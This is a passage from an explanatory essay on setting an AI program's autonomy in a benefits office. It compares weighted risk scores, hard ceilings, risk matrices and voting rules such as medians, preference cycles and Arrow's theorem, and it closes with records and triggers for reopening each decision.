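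The dimensions need no weights, because any one of them can raise the tier. The framework also treats an average score of 1.5 or more as a sign of medium risk, but this never changes the result. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in the middle tier or higher.

One of the framework's examples is an agent that advises people on decisions. Its average score is only 1.42, but it may handle regulated data such as medical records. Handling such data scores 3, so the agent goes into the top tier.

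With this method, a single score can change a system's tier. Liu and colleagues give an agent that makes purchases and payments a 1 for its authority to act, and it ends up in the middle tier. But their rubric assigns a 3 to full authority to carry out transactions, which would put the agent in the top tier. They acknowledge that people may score the same system differently.

They also expect critics to find the method too restrictive. In their examples, four of seven types of agent are in the top tier and none are in the lowest. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that finding a high-risk property early lets developers build safeguards.

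That reply works better for some dimensions than for others. If the benefits office counted claimants' records as regulated data, all three of its decisions would be in the top tier, even correcting a postcode. Sensitive records need protection against leaks, but having an official approve each new postcode wouldn't provide it. A ceiling on autonomy should therefore depend on measures that help determine who should decide.

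The office could set two limits. The program may not expose people to more errors than they accept, and when the agreement index is below 0.5, meaning that fewer than about 89% of people give the same verdict, an official must make the decision. The office could then choose among the remaining arrangements by cost.

- For an address, both ceilings allow any arrangement. A review would cost $2 and prevent $0.10 of harm, so the program decides alone (M).
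- For a claim, both ceilings again allow any arrangement. A review costs $6 and prevents $7.20 of harm, so an official reviews each decision (S).
- For ending a payment, the program makes 5 errors per 1,000 and people accept only 4, which rules out machine control. Review would reduce the errors to 3, but the agreement index is only 0.1, so an official has to decide (H).

If cost were the only consideration, the program would end payments without review, because a review costs $18 and prevents only $6 of harm. Even the risk ceiling alone would therefore cost the office a net $12 per decision. The office should publish such figures so that people can judge whether the protection is worth the money.

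The risk ceiling has to apply to officials too. If officials wrongly ended 8 payments per 1,000, letting them decide would expose people to twice as many errors as those people accept. The office could let the program challenge an official's decision before it took effect, or stop ending payments until it had fixed the problem. A law that requires an official to decide is also a ceiling, but one the office can't adjust.

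### Testing the decision on payments

The two methods give the same result for addresses and claims, but not for ending a payment. There, the weighted score allows shared control, while the ceilings require an official to decide. In the weighted score, the low score for cost partly offset the strong disagreement.

The office can test this result by changing the weights. If it raises the weight on disagreement from a third to 40% and splits the rest equally between cost and risk, the total for ending a payment rises from 57 to just over 60, and the decision goes to an official. If only cost counted, the total would be 25 and the program would end payments without an official. So the weighted score can lead to any of the three arrangements, depending on weights that reasonable people could dispute.

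The choice of weights doesn't affect the other two decisions. All three scores for correcting an address are below 0.30, and all three for approving a claim are between 0.30 and 0.60, so any weighted average stays in the same band. The office only needs to agree on weights for payments.

The total also depends on the formulas behind the scores. If the office gave a risk score of 1 to any program that made more errors than people accept, the total for ending a payment would be 72 instead of 57. The program's error rate affects both the cost score and the risk score, so the weighted average partly counts it twice.

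Ceilings need the same kind of test. Any agreement threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.6 gives the results above, but a threshold of 0.7 would also require officials to decide claims. The limit on errors leaves less room for change. If people accepted 5 wrongly ended payments per 1,000 instead of 4, the risk ceiling would allow machine control, and only the disagreement would keep the decision with an official.

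AURA partly addresses the problem with averages by also calculating how unevenly the risk is spread, on a scale from 0 to 100, and recommending a closer look at any score far above the rest. Its formula gives 17 for correcting an address, 14 for approving a claim and 53 for ending a payment. A company can also add a rule that sends certain cases to a person whatever their total, which amounts to a ceiling.

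AURA's own example, in which an agent fills in a sign-up form on an untrusted website, shows why such rules are needed. The action scored 0.80 for risks to consent, but its total was 58, just below the cut-off for passing it to a person. The agent had to confirm the user's email address and identity before continuing, which may well have been enough, but the total alone wouldn't show that consent was the problem.

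### When one value can't make up for another

A weighted average assumes that a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a fall of 0.1 in the cost score offsets a rise of 0.1 in disagreement. This assumption is reasonable when the same person gains and loses and would accept the trade. For example, a claimant may prefer a decision this week to a slightly more accurate one next month.

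Adding savings and harms into a single total is much less reasonable when different people gain and lose. The office saves $18 by skipping a review, but a claimant who wrongly loses an income may fall behind on the rent and be evicted. Skipping thousands of reviews would save the office more money, but the eviction would be just as serious for that claimant.

Some values are also incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. No fact establishes how many dollars of savings equal a claimant's interest in having a person consider the case. An office can still choose between the savings and that interest, but giving one a weight of 0.33 would make the choice look like a measurement.

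However, people do make such trades, and a ceiling can be too rigid. Hardly anyone would insist on reducing wrongly ended payments from 4.1 to 4.0 per 1,000 if it cost a million dollars per case, since the money could help far more claimants in other ways. The office should therefore keep ceilings only for the few things people would refuse to trade at any realistic price, and weigh the rest against each other.

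### Adding positions on an ordered scale

Many organisations don't measure risk in dollars or errors. They rate frequency and severity on short scales and add or multiply the ratings. Suppose the benefits office uses these two scales:

| Level | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Harm per error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Up to $10 |
| 2 | Up to 10 | Up to $100 |
| 3 | Up to 15 | Up to $1,000 |
| 4 | Up to 20 | Up to $10,000 |

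Approving a claim gets 4 for frequency and 3 for harm, a total of 7, while ending a payment gets 1 and 4, a total of 5. The office would conclude that approving claims is riskier, although ending payments has the higher expected harm ($15 against $12). Multiplying the scores instead of adding them makes the error worse, with results of 12 and 4.

The scales fail because their steps have different sizes. One step up the harm scale means ten times the harm, while one step up the frequency scale means only five more errors. If each frequency step also meant ten times as many errors (up to 1, 10 and 100 per 1,000), both decisions would total 6, which is about right. Adding the levels would then work because it roughly amounts to multiplying the real quantities.

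Most ordered scales have no such rule behind their steps. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on computer security, suggests replacing the numbers with the letters A to E as a simple test. The order is still clear, but nobody can calculate B times C.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that tables which combine frequency and severity ratings can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. They can do worse than random choice when the more severe events are rarer, which is common. The benefits office fits this pattern because the program makes its most harmful errors less often than its errors on claims.

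Krisper recommends estimating real quantities instead of using such tables, and giving a range where the quantities are uncertain. This works for money and error rates but less well for consent, for example. AURA's score of 0.80 for consent may not mean twice as much risk as 0.40, even though it looks more precise than a rating of "high". Where the office can't find a real unit, it can still set a maximum rating, because checking whether a rating is above "medium" only requires knowing the order of the ratings.

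### Turning different preferences into one level

The agreement index measures how much people agree, but not which level to choose when they disagree. Suppose five people choose their preferred level of autonomy on a five-level scale, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The average is 2.8, which isn't a level, and averaging assumes that the steps between levels are equal. The median, or middle answer, is 2.

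Level 2 beats every other level in a one-on-one vote if each person likes levels less the further they are from their favourite. The three people who favour level 1 or 2 all prefer 2 to any higher level, and everyone except the person who favours level 1 prefers 2 to 1. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, under this condition, the middle favourite wins such votes for any odd number of voters, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. With an even number, the office needs a rule for ties, such as choosing the lower of the two middle levels.

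The median also gives people less reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants level 4 could raise the average by asking for level 5, but the median would still be 2.

### When every option loses to another

The median rule can fail if people's preferences don't follow the scale. Suppose three equal groups rank human, shared and machine control for ending payments:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
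|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | H | S | M |
| Group 2 | S | M | H |
| Group 3 | M | H | S |

Majorities of two to one prefer human to shared control (groups 1 and 3), shared to machine control (groups 1 and 2), and machine to human control (groups 2 and 3). These preferences form a cycle, so each arrangement loses to another.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. If the office puts H against S and then the winner against M, machine control wins. If it starts with S against M, human control wins, and if it starts with M against H, shared control wins. The cycle remains even if the groups are unequal, as long as each has less than half the votes.

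Group 3 causes the problem because it ranks shared control (S) last, although S lies between H and M on the scale. Someone could reasonably hold this view. They may think that the program decides better than an official, but that an official who decides alone at least reads the file. Under shared control, they might expect the official to approve everything, including the program's mistakes, and claimants to be unsure whom to blame.

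Some evidence supports this view. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI led to losses in decision-making tasks. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between AI alone, AI with human supervision and a person with AI advice. In interviews, however, they said they wanted meaningful rather than symbolic human oversight. Participants weren't asked to rank the three options, so the study can't show how many would put shared control last.

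An office that asked people only for their favourite would miss the cycle. It would find a third in favour of each arrangement and choose the median, shared control, without learning that two-thirds preferred human control to shared control. It should ask for full rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains a condition, found by the economist Amartya Sen, that rules out cycles. Among any three options, there must be at least one that nobody ranks first, that nobody ranks second, or that nobody ranks last. If nobody ranks shared control last, for instance, these three options can't form a cycle.

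The office could also describe shared control more precisely. People in group 3 may be thinking of an official who clicks "approve" all day. Some of them might no longer rank shared control last if the office offered a review in which officials had 20 minutes per file and caught 80% of planted errors. Discussion may also help, since evidence from deliberative polls suggests it can lead people to judge the options along a shared scale.

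A different voting rule won't necessarily solve the problem. If each person gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their last, three equal groups produce a three-way tie. More generally, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent order.
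- It follows a unanimous preference.
- It compares two options using only how people rank those two.
- It doesn't let one person dictate the result.

The theorem also applies to rankings by different criteria. If the office only ranked H, S and M separately by cost, risk and agreement, it would face the same problem in combining those rankings as in combining the rankings of three voters. It could avoid this problem by also using the amounts of cost, risk and agreement, but then it would again need the disputed exchange rates.

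### Who counts as a voter

The median also depends on whom the office asks. Suppose people name these favourites for ending payments:

| | H | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 15% | 20% | 65% |

In a representative sample with 20% claimants, 54% favour machine control, so the median is M. If the office weights claimants and everyone else equally as groups, the median is S. If it asks only claimants, the median is H.

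The real differences may be smaller. In the American survey by Dong and colleagues, about a fifth of a representative sample claimed benefits. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants' answers averaged 5.9 points lower than other people's. The gap in Britain was 5.7 points. But in a later experiment by Dong and colleagues, claimants gave faster decisions only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while both groups gave accuracy similar weight. An office that took its weights from the general public would therefore give speed more weight than claimants would.

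One proposal is to give people votes in proportion to their stake. In a choice between two options, this produces the greatest total benefit if the stakes are measured correctly. It would give each claimant, who may lose their whole income, more votes than each taxpayer, who loses a few cents. But someone has to decide what counts as a stake and compare one person's with another's. Gabriel notes that methods for combining preferences can't settle whose views count. Before ending a payment, the office should at least calculate the result for claimants separately. If it differs from the overall result, the office should have to explain why it overrode the people who bear the losses.

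### The record to keep

The office should record who set each weight and ceiling, what evidence they used, whom they consulted and what result the other method gave, so that it can revisit its choices and outsiders can challenge them. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for companies' AI agents, requires the head of the business line to score an agent's potential impact and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the score. The second signature makes it harder for a manager who wants to automate a process to understate the danger. Both signers work for the company, so a public office that adopts this rule could also require a signature from someone who represents claimants.

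The record should also specify in advance what would reopen each decision. The benefits office can calculate some of these triggers from its own figures.

| Decision | Current arrangement | Finding that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an address | M | More than 12 errors per 1,000 |
| Approving a claim | S | A catch rate below 50%, or an agreement index below 0.5 |
| Ending a payment | H | An agreement index of 0.5 or more |

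If the catch rate for claims fell below 50%, a $6 review would prevent less than $6 of harm. An office that applied the cost rule mechanically would then remove the review, and the program would gain autonomy because officials were careless. The office should first find out why officials were missing errors and whether it could fix the cause.

If people agreed more about ending payments, the program could have shared control at most, because it would still make more errors than people accept. Under shared control, reviewers would have to catch at least 20% of the errors to lower the rate from 5 to 4 per 1,000. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which would not have been enough.

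The office should also reopen a decision after a cluster of incidents, since one error may signal more. If the program corrects 250 addresses a day, the office should expect about one error a day. If errors were independent, five or more would occur on only about one day in 270, so five in a day probably have a common cause.

The office should revisit all three decisions when it adopts a new model, because both the error rate and the reviewers' catch rate may change. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent gets new tools, wider access to data or a different setting. Public views can change too, so the office should repeat its surveys with the same questions and groups. Otherwise, it can't tell whether people have changed their minds or it has asked different people.

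Each trigger needs a named person to watch for it and a temporary arrangement to use once it occurs. If the address program exceeded its error limit, for example, officials could review every correction until the office found the cause. A change in the law should also be a trigger. In the Australian case, the law changed but the department did not reconsider what its software was allowed to decide.
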